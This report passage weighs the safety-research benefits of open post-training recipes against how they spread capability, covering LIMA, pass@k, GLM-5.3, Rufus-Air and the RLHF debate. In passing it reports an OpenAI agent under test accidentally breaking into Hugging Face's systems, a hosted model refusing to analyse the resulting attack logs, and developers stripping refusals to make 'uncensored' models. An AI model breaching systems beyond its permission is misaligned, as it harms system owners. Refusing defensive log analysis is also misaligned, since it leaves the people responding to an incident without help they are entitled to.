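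InfoQ (2021) credits this justification to Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's three founders. Leahy told VentureBeat that open models would let academics study the technology "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". Stella Biderman, who later helped run EleutherAI, wrote in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the model's limitations and biases. EleutherAI's stated aims still include ensuring that the ability to study such models is not "restricted to a handful of companies".

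A researcher who wants to know why a model refuses one request and accepts another needs to see the examples used in its post-training. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that preference training had made Olmo 3 more willing to comply with harmful requests, and traced part of the change to individual pairs of answers in the training data. With only the finished model, Goodfire could have observed the behaviour but would have had to guess at the cause. It also needed the preference data, the copies of the model saved during training, the training recipe and the tests. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says more generally that researchers without weights, data and methods are "left studying a black box".

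Lambert, who led post-training on Ai2's Olmo models until he left in 2026, calls the institute's best work "research infrastructure" in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. Ai2 could never answer all the interesting questions about training on its own, so it published recipes that let other people study them. He also wants a diverse set of open models as a check on concentrated power and on a narrow view of frontier safety. But he reports that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind the companies' as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. This weakens the worry about spreading capability, since publishing recipes that far behind reveals little. It also weakens the case for the research, because findings from an old style of pipeline may not apply to the newest systems.

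Supporters also argue that secrecy hides mistakes. By August 2026 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open-weight models. The signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release.

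In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) described an incident from that summer in which an OpenAI agent under test accidentally broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds, so its staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China. The incident is a good argument for open weights but does little to support open recipes, because Hugging Face needed a model it could run, not instructions for training one.

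Some supporters of open release argue that the technology will spread anyway. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, wrote that "there is no stopping the open-source ecosystem" and that an American ban would leave bad actors free to use models published elsewhere. But if somebody else would soon have published an equally good recipe, the first release did little harm and also little for research. Supporters therefore need to explain why open release helps researchers more than it helps people who would misuse the models. EleutherAI argued that a rich and dangerous organization can copy a method in private, while a university can only use what somebody publishes. This argument fails if the people most likely to misuse a model have as little money and skill as the academics, or less.

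Another weak point of the infrastructure view is that a company could let approved outsiders run experiments on its own pipeline, which would allow some of the research without a public release. Supporters have to assume that companies won't do this on a useful scale, or will keep out the researchers most likely to embarrass them.

### Open pipelines as a way to spread capability

The opposing case, which might be called the proliferation view, starts from the fact that a base model is little use to a business or a criminal until post-training turns it into an assistant. If most people who download the code want a working assistant, and nobody can recall the code once it is out, then each better recipe makes more usable AI available while adding only a modest amount of safety research. Open replication may also push companies to develop better products faster, since it is harder to make money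 from last year's product when a free copy exists.

Leahy moved some way towards this view. In 2022 he and Sid Black, another EleutherAI founder, left to start Conjecture, an alignment research company that kept its research private by default. According to EleutherAI's retrospective on that period, Louis Castricato left the same volunteer group to start CarperAI and work on RLHF. CarperAI made trlX.

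Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was meant to limit the spread of information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. It sorted projects into three levels: staff could discuss secret projects only with people on a written list, private projects only with particular groups, and public projects with anyone. A new project that could conceivably advance capabilities started out secret. Publishing a private project required agreement from everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Staff were not even supposed to reveal that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for faster training, because that could draw attention to the technique.

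Conjecture justified these rules with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. Conjecture also warned in the policy that it could never take back anything it had made public.

Leahy had a reason for secrecy that applies directly to alignment pipelines. He suggested that poor alignment might be one of the main limits on how useful current models were, in which case alignment research could easily make them more powerful. This is the central claim of the proliferation view. But he denied having changed his mind about openness. He said EleutherAI had never promised to release everything and had kept at least two discoveries to itself for a time, including that models reason better when prompted to write out their steps. He still thought that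 releasing GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had probably been right because interpretability researchers had used it, though he allowed that it may have been a mistake. The main change was that Conjecture wanted to keep its work private by default and share it only after a deliberate decision, which Leahy had found difficult to arrange in an open community of volunteers.

Other people worried about AI risk were divided too. When Stability AI released its StableLM language models in April 2023, a member of an AI safety forum said the release was good for capabilities but bad for alignment, and that it would add to the pressure on rival developers to hurry. One person who replied predicted that open models without safety training would follow, but thought none of them came close to threatening civilization. Another suggested that such releases might help by making problems visible while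 they were still survivable.

Lambert holds the infrastructure view, but he also made some of the points that best support the critics. In *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* (Interconnects, 2023), he complained that the capabilities of open models were leaving safety tools "in the dust". Public leaderboards ranked models on helpfulness. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unexpected outputs, took place almost entirely inside private companies, which he thought did it mainly to protect their reputations. Most users of open models were small companies trying to build a proof of concept, and it was unclear who would pay to make a freely available model less harmful.

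Lambert compared the open projects with Anthropic's published procedure. After SFT and preference training for helpfulness, Anthropic had a model judge answers against written principles, trained a second preference model on those judgments, and ran reinforcement learning again to produce a helpful and harmless model. Open developers had only reached SFT. Some were moving away from harmlessness by deleting refusals from popular training sets to make "uncensored" models, which scored better on automatic tests of helpfulness.

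He wanted leaderboards to include tests of bias or alignment, and thought Hugging Face should offer RLHF as a service so that developers could make a model safer before uploading it. He did not conclude that open developers should stop. The gap could be temporary, since an open community that builds helpful models first may add safety training later, as Ai2 did with Tülu 3. His remark about users was one well-placed person's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use open pipelines mainly for safety research.

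In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) develop the misuse argument in more detail. They consider anything that reduces the resources needed to adapt a downloaded model, including LoRA, machine-written training data like Alpaca's, and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Quantization and LoRA together had already cut the memory needed for fine-tuning about 15-fold. An open alignment recipe also reduces the resources needed, because it saves its users much trial and error.

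Chan and colleagues give the example of a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. They assume that cheaper fine-tuning can change the effort and danger involved, but not how much the group wants to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the group values the attack at 10 units but the effort and danger total 12, so it does nothing. A model fine-tuned to coach the group through the difficult steps might reduce that total to 9, making the attack worthwhile. If the police also used cheap fine-tuning to catch more plotters, the total could rise above 10 again. Chan and colleagues judge that attackers gain more than defenders, so they expect more groups to find attacks worthwhile.

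Their second argument is about oversight. People who can't afford to train a strong model alone can pool their computers, or combine models that different people have trained for different skills. More models would then need testing for dangerous abilities, and expert testing is slow and expensive. It would be hard to impose that cost on scattered developers, some of them anonymous.

Chan and colleagues treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and make claims only about hazard, meaning how severe and common the sources of harm are. They thought that the models of 2023 gave little help with chemical weapons, and their argument is about later ones. They did not know whether attackers could get suitable training data. They also list benefits, including academic safety research, models for minority languages and a counterweight to powerful companies. They recommend developing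 safeguards quickly, such as models that resist fine-tuning for harmful tasks, but do not call for an end to cheap fine-tuning.

### Why the answer may depend on the component and the base model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". A developer can be open to different degrees about safety methods, goals, data, source code, scientific ideas and capabilities. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good, but he worried that openness about code and science could make the race between developers closer. For example, a developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety work and still finish first. If published code cuts its lead to two months, it can no longer do all of that work without falling behind.

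Alignment pipelines fit awkwardly into these categories. Tülu 3's refusal examples belong with safety methods, while its mathematics problems and checking programs belong with capability, and the same training code runs equally well on both. Someone who accepts Bostrom's division might therefore publish the refusal data and safety tests but hold back the reasoning data. This would give less protection than it seems to, since anyone can reverse the labels on a set of refusals. It would also have made some research impossible, such as Goodfire's, which needed the whole preference dataset because Goodfire did not know in advance which examples were weakening Olmo 3's refusals.

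Others would treat releases differently depending on how capable the model is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this position in a July 2026 company statement. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. He argued that open weights may carry more risk because nobody can withdraw them and their use is hard to monitor, but that testing should decide each case. He disputed the open letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He feared that in biology it favours attackers, who might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years.

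EleutherAI set a similar limit in its original argument. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". Amodei and much of the open community therefore disagree partly about where to set the threshold and who should check whether a model has crossed it.

A threshold is easier to apply to weights than to a recipe. A tester can examine a finished model on the day of its release, and those weights will not change. A recipe has no fixed strength because its results depend on the base model, as Ai2 showed when it moved its Tülu data from Llama to Qwen. Anyone who thinks model strength is what matters should probably care most about who releases strong base models, and much less about who publishes instructions for post-training them.

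Two other writers accept much of the case for caution but still want more open work. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concedes that users can often strip out guardrails and that developers can't recall a released model. He concludes that the United States should pay for safer open models, because Chinese ones will otherwise fill the market. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, rejects unconditional openness and asks for "a serious research commons with the resources to compete". Both assume that funding and design can improve the balance between benefit and harm.

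### Who gains from each position

Almost everyone in this argument has an interest in its outcome. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) lists those interests. Open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia benefits when many customers train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Academics depend on open models for their research, and Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, includes himself among them.

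The open projects have their own funders and allegiances. Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open AI for science. Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Lambert's Interconnects signed the 2026 letter. According to Interconnects, Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for the open science of frontier AI. He accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture (using government rules to keep out competitors) in its campaign against Chinese companies that train on Claude's answers. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that protecting American companies from competition was never his goal.

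However, financial interest doesn't predict positions very well. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though both depend on selling access to closed models, which left Anthropic as the only frontier company to decline. Signing may have required little of them, since the letter did not commit anyone to releasing a model. A financial motive also doesn't make an argument wrong, and most of the arguments here depend on facts that someone without a stake could in principle check.

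### Four disputed quantities

The views disagree mainly about the size of four marginal effects. A marginal effect is the difference between what happens with a release and what would have happened without it.

| Quantity | Value that favours the infrastructure view | Value that favours the proliferation view | Value that favours a case-by-case view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability added | Small compared with what people can get from a base model by good prompting | Large: the recipe makes a model able or usable where it was not before | Large for some components or base models and small for others |
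| Time by which release brings the capability forward | Weeks or a few months | A year or more | Short for copies of known methods, long for new ones |
| Safety research that would not otherwise exist | A lot, and developers of the strongest models use it | Little, or mostly work that private access would have allowed | A lot from some components, such as preference data, and little from the rest |
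| Harm caused | Little beyond what people could do with other tools | Substantial, and growing with each better recipe | Close to none for weak models, rising steeply for strong ones |

The answer depends on more than one row. A recipe could add a lot of capability and still do little damage if an equivalent was about to appear anyway. For example, if misuse of a certain kind of assistant causes 10 units of harm a month, bringing that assistant forward by three months adds 30 units, and bringing it forward by three years adds 360. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagree more about the second row than the first.

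The same reasoning applies to the benefits. A safety finding that arrives three months early helps little unless a developer needs it during those months. It could help a lot if it exposes a fault in a training method that companies are about to use on a much stronger model.

A recipe and a set of finished weights will also have different values in every row, because a recipe does nothing without a base model. Evidence that people misuse downloaded models therefore bears on a recipe only to the extent that the recipe helped make or alter those models.

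Harm is probably the hardest of the four to measure. Researchers usually name the models and data they used in their papers, but someone who retrains a model to write fraudulent emails has good reason to hide it, and the victims can't tell which model wrote the emails. A short list of known cases would support the infrastructure view only if investigators had a good chance of finding any others.

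## Whether post-training adds capability or brings out what the base model has

If post-training only changes how a model presents its answers, a published recipe gives people little that the base model didn't already offer. A recipe spreads more capability if post-training teaches new skills, because it shows others how to train those skills into a model. Evidence from 2023 mostly suggested that post-training changes presentation, but evidence from 2026 suggests that it teaches skills, at least for programming and other work that takes many steps.

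### What a thousand examples can do

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Meta, tested how little post-training a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts, all answered in the same helpful-assistant style.

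Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had supplied Alpaca's training data. LIMA also did better than an Alpaca model of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples. LIMA could hold a conversation even though none of its 1,000 examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

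From these results Zhou and colleagues argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Refusal also seemed to need few examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining some or all of a request, yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

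The experiment shows that a builder with a strong base model can get a pleasant general assistant very cheaply. It is weaker evidence about skill, because a person choosing between two answers may not notice which is correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on the LIMA examples with one tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as grade-school mathematics. The specialized model did far better at the task. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers, it preferred the LIMA-style model's more often, even though many were wrong. A preference test can therefore miss an improvement in problem-solving that a thousand examples produced.

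### Copying ChatGPT's manner

The apparent success of Alpaca and Vicuna prompted Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues to carry out a more sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. On a set of 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

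Results differed on tests with right answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered by Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 and the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. Training on ChatGPT conversations lowered that LLaMA's score to 15 and the smaller LLaMA's from 17 to 10. Training on more conversations didn't improve coding or general knowledge either, but using a larger base model did.

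The models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the tuned one 81%. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time on a second try. Tuning also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. One imitation model explained the difference between two machine learning methods with an overview, a bulleted list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely inaccurate.

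Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation of company assistants mostly transferred style, and they concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead. Targeted imitation, however, did transfer a specific ability. When they trained the larger LLaMA on 6,000 machine-written questions and answers in the style of the factual test, its score rose from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's.

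This early work suggests that recipes like Alpaca's gave away little knowledge or problem-solving ability. They did make models much easier to use. In the imitation study, the tuned models stayed on task, while the base models often failed to follow instructions at all. An expert can often get around this failure by putting worked examples in the prompt, as with GPT-3, but many people wouldn't know to try.

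That difference matters for misuse because fluent manner is a large part of what some criminals need, such as those writing emails that must sound like a bank. Someone seeking instructions for a dangerous chemical needs correct facts, and a confident model with weak facts may simply mislead them. A training recipe that changes only manner therefore probably helps fraud and spam more than technically difficult attacks. Neither team measured what an unskilled or malicious user gains, so the size of this effect is a guess. Manner also includes caution. The imitation models became less toxic than the base models because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

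### Pass@k and the dispute over reinforcement learning

RLVR rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to imitate, so the model could in principle discover methods it had not seen in any example. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this happened, and much of the disagreement concerned a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

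If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 70% of the time but never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, problem A | Base model, problem B | Base model, average | Tuned model, average |
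|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 35% |
| 8 | 57% | 15% | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the tuned model looks almost six times as good as the base model. By 16 attempts, the base model has overtaken it, because it occasionally solves problems that the tuned model no longer solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared several Qwen 2.5 base models and one Llama base model with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The tuned models did better when given few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points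 ahead at 128 attempts.

A model that gets hundreds of tries at a mathematics problem might guess the right answer. To check, the team read the working for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model to 23 of 25. On a much harder competition, the base model produced valid working for five of the six rarely solved problems that the team could judge. So luck explains some of the result but not most of it.

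Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, by contrast, could enable a model to solve problems its base model couldn't, because the model learned new ways of reasoning from a stronger one. They suggested that reinforcement learning might also take models beyond their base model's abilities if it were done on a larger scale, or in environments where a model acts over many turns.

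Other work from the same year gave mixed evidence. *ProRL* (2025) reported that much longer reinforcement learning produced gains that the starting model did not match when given extra attempts. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported large gains on some models from rewards assigned at random. A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so those models can't have learned new mathematics from it. Training must have strengthened some useful habit they already had. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can bring out existing ability, but it also suggests that a recipe that works well on one base model may not work on another. The question was still disputed in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that training can take reasoning beyond the base model.

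The dispute matters less for the spread of capability than it may seem to. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can pay for the attempts and recognize the success. An attacker testing exploits against a copy of a program can often do both, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Someone with 128 different sets of laboratory instructions has no easy way to find the correct one. A recipe that raises the success rate on the first attempt gives that person something they could not have got from the base model.

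Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model can't go back to fix a mistake. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it finishes the job about once in a million attempts. If tuning raises that rate to 90% per step, it finishes about one time in eight. The base model could already perform every step, but in practice only the tuned model can do the job.

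### GLM-5.3 and training on longer tasks

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that comes close to a direct test of how much post-training can add. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". The scores before and after were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
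| Command-line tasks, newer version (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Long software projects (SWE-Marathon) | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| Expert questions with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Exploits completed out of 869, two-hour limit (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 |
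| Exploits completed out of 869, six-hour limit (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outside rankings also show a clear improvement. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 53. In a software engineering ranking that KrASIA reported, GLM-5.3 came second and GLM-5.2 fifth. Some of the gain may come from doing more work per task, since the average cost per task on the Intelligence Index rose from $0.44 to $0.68.

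According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Z.ai improved the model by extending the recipe it had used for GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model attempts a task. In one, the model received a machine learning engineer's working setup and had to find out why a training run had slowed down, then prove that its fix didn't make the results worse. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build many of them. For each task, a separate grader agent checked that the task was solvable and scored the attempts. Z.ai accepted the grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work.

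Z.ai intended part of the security gain, since it added tasks that rewarded the model for finding vulnerabilities. But the model's ability to exploit them improved more than the company had planned, and Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Training on general software work and some defensive security tasks seems to have improved attack skills too, which makes it harder to publish only the harmless parts of a pipeline.

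ExploitBench gives partial credit for the stages of an attack, so a score of 54.4 doesn't mean the model broke into 54% of its targets. Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, scored 32.2, but when the American and British AI safety institutes tested it on the same 41 tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on a target, the most severe outcome. ExploitGym is easier to interpret because it counts completed tasks.

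The GLM-5.3 results don't settle the pass@k dispute, because Z.ai compared two post-trained models, mostly on single attempts, and didn't report what the shared base model could do with hundreds. On ExploitGym, raising GLM-5.2's time limit from two hours to six let it complete only ten more tasks, still far fewer than GLM-5.3 completed in two hours. This is only a hint, since a longer run isn't the same as many fresh attempts, but at least on this test, more time didn't make up for the missing training.

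Base-model training also now includes some of what used to be left to post-training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model of this generation, describes a base trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, including a late phase with long records of AI agents at work. Such a base has already had a good deal of training in acting as an agent before post-training begins. This may be why Z.ai's extra post-training worked so well, and the same environments might improve an older base much less.

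### Rufus-Air, stage by stage

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights but not the new environments or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the run. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes a pipeline that others can follow much more closely. It documents eight stages of post-training on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an older and smaller Z.ai model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. The researchers used public datasets for SFT, mostly public sources for the later stages, and no new human labelling.

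The table shows the change on some of the tests each stage targeted. The baseline for SFT is GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished assistant built on the same base model. The baseline for every other stage is the model just before that stage.

| Stage | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| SFT | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) +6.6; graduate-level science (GPQA) −5.7 |
| Reasoning RL | GPQA +5.3; AIME 2025 −2.8 |
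| Coding RL | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) +7.3 |
| Instruction-following RL | Precise instructions (IFBench) +14.0; instructions over several turns (Multi-challenge) +24.7 |
| General agent RL | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) +7.8; simulated customer service (Tau2-Retail) +9.8 |
| Coding agent RL | Terminal-Bench 2.1 +1.4; repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) +2.2 |
| Search agent RL | Hard web searches (BrowseComp) +3.0; questions with conflicting sources (Seal-0) +5.4 |
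| RLHF | Difficult chat prompts +6.0; creative writing +14.4 |

A few of these changes are small enough to be noise. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a fall of 2.8 points amounts to less than one problem. The SWE-bench gain had disappeared by the end of the pipeline. The science score also seems to have dropped during coding RL and recovered afterwards, though Chang and colleagues measured it differently at different stages.

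The finished Rufus-Air model is a cleaner test of the recipe because the Amazon team tested it in the same way as GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, two assistants built on the same base. On graduate-level science, Rufus-Air scored 75.6, GLM-4.5-Air 73.9 and INTELLECT-3 72.4. On the 2026 mathematics competition, Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air scored almost the same. But on SWE-bench Verified, Rufus-Air scored 65.6, GLM-4.5-Air 50.6 and INTELLECT-3 46.0, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 they scored 42.7, 24.7 and 25.8 respectively. Different post-training thus affected what the models could do with tools far more than how much science they knew. GLM-5.3 shows a similar imbalance, as it made considerable progress in coding but was much less accurate than other leading models on a test of factual knowledge.

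Rufus-Air's coding results bear on the pass@k dispute. The coding stage raised the score from 68.6 to 75.9 with one attempt per problem, but only from 85.1 to 87.4 with eight. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the model could already sometimes solve, as Yue's team would expect. Eight attempts are too few to show whether the earlier version would catch up if given more.

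In the last stage, RLHF, Chang and colleagues aimed for concise, helpful and harmless answers, using a public reward model with 8 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its effects differed greatly from those of the other stages. Both chat scores rose considerably, while the other tests they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Rufus-Air still scored 53.0 on creative writing, below the 60.3 of Z.ai's own assistant. In this pipeline, RLHF mostly changed how the model presented its answers, which is what people in 2023 thought all post-training did.

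RLHF's effect on safety is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues say they included the stage partly because no earlier stage checked for harmful answers, but their benchmarks include no safety test. During instruction-following RL, they also cut the number of conversations in which the model should decline, to keep it from refusing too often.

### Where the capability is, and who can use it

The results point to two parts of a modern pipeline as the main sources of capability. One is SFT data that contains long reasoning or complete records of agents at work. Rufus-Air's 9 million SFT examples came from 17 public datasets, and stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote many of the answers. Training on these answers is distillation, which even Yue's team found could give a model new abilities. Distillation probably explains much of Rufus-Air's skill with tools. Before the coding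 agent stage, the model scored 38.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 14 points above Z.ai's assistant.

The other is reinforcement learning in environments with a reliable automatic grader. In Tülu 3 this training added a few points on mathematics and following precise instructions, but GLM-5.3 shows that it can now add far more when a company builds enough realistic tasks. Refusal examples, ordinary chat data and preference comparisons for tone add much less capability, so publishing them gives little help to someone who wants a more capable model. Publishing agent environments and graders helps quite a lot.

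A group needs substantial computing power to use that help. Rufus-Air's SFT stage ran for about 13 days on 512 GPUs, which would cost about $320,000 at the $2 per GPU hour assumed earlier for Ai2's models. Scores levelled off during the first of three passes through the data, so a group that stopped after one pass might spend closer to $110,000. The reinforcement learning stages each used between 64 and 256 GPUs, and the service that runs the coding agents' isolated test machines costs about $10,000 a month. Chang and colleagues describe the recipe as suitable for a team with tens of eight-GPU machines. Many companies and some national research centres have that much hardware, but few university laboratories and hardly any volunteer groups do.

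Gains like GLM-5.3's would be even harder to reproduce. Z.ai hasn't disclosed what the extra training cost, but in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert quotes the company as crediting "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". He argues that nobody can simply distil environments, or the systems needed to run them at scale, from another company's model. The Amazon team's results support him. Its coding agent stage used 128 GPUs and about 4,000 tasks from public collections, and gained 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Z.ai gained 7.2 on the same test, from a much higher starting point. Amazon stopped because its compute allocation ran out, while the model was still improving, so more training on the public tasks may produce larger gains, but a group with even less compute would have to stop sooner.

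A small group with an open recipe therefore can't expect a broad improvement like GLM-5.3's from its own training, but it may do better with a narrow goal. In the imitation study, training on 6,000 synthetic questions closed most of a gap on one kind of task, and LoRA makes such training cheaper. The group would still need good examples of the skill, which it may lack if the skill is rare or dangerous.

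It can also take the easier route of downloading a model someone else has trained. The page for GLM-5.3's weights recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month. People with little compute get nearly all of the new capability from the weights, and the recipe is useful to them mainly for the changes it lets them make. A company with a few hundred GPUs and a good base model can gain a great deal from the recipe itself.

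AI agents may make post-training expertise easier to get before computing gets cheaper. PostTrainBench, one of the tests in Z.ai's model card, measures how well an AI agent can post-train another model. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8.

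## Whether the capability would have spread anyway

The marginal effect of a release depends on how much sooner people get a capability and how many would never have got it otherwise. Suppose volunteers publish a chat model in April and a company would have published an equally good one in July. Most users get such a model three months sooner. A small firm that couldn't have accepted the company's licence gains more, because it couldn't have used the July model at all.

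A release can also have a large effect even if someone else would probably have published the same recipe soon. If there is a 70% chance that a rival would publish it three months later, and a 30% chance that nobody would for two years, the release brings the recipe forward by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 24 = 9.3 months on average. More than three-quarters of that comes from the less likely case.

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

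The fullest argument of this kind is about the invention of RLHF, not its replication. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, later ran the team that applied it to language models, and left at the start of 2021. In early 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, he defended that work against people in AI safety who thought it had mainly sped up AI development.

Christiano argued that the work had benefits because harder alignment schemes use the same machinery. In debate, for example, two models argue in front of a human judge, and training again depends on scarce, expensive human judgements. The simple version had to work before anyone could study how it fails, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical.

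He thought the harm from RLHF's commercial effects was small. SFT on good examples worked nearly as well, and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it for profit. He argued that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate language models for longer and then invest in them more abruptly, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay. One reader objected that people might instead use the delay to agree not to rush.

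Oliver Habryka disagreed about the commercial effect. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, most of it due to RLHF. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the work. He said the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build an RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

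Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it through a simple chat page, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since 2020. He expected that people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka also complained that people had told him two inconsistent things, that RLHF would happen anyway and that their own work on it was valuable because it might not happen otherwise. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do it, and that doing it early let him start sooner on the next problem. His answer is coherent, but doing the work early also gave commercial use a head start. To conclude that the work was good on balance, one has to think that a few months mattered more to safety research than to the companies'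 race.

### What $10 billion buys

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they agreed on what to count. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google. An extra $10 billion would be a rise of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept a rise of that size. He estimated that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year.

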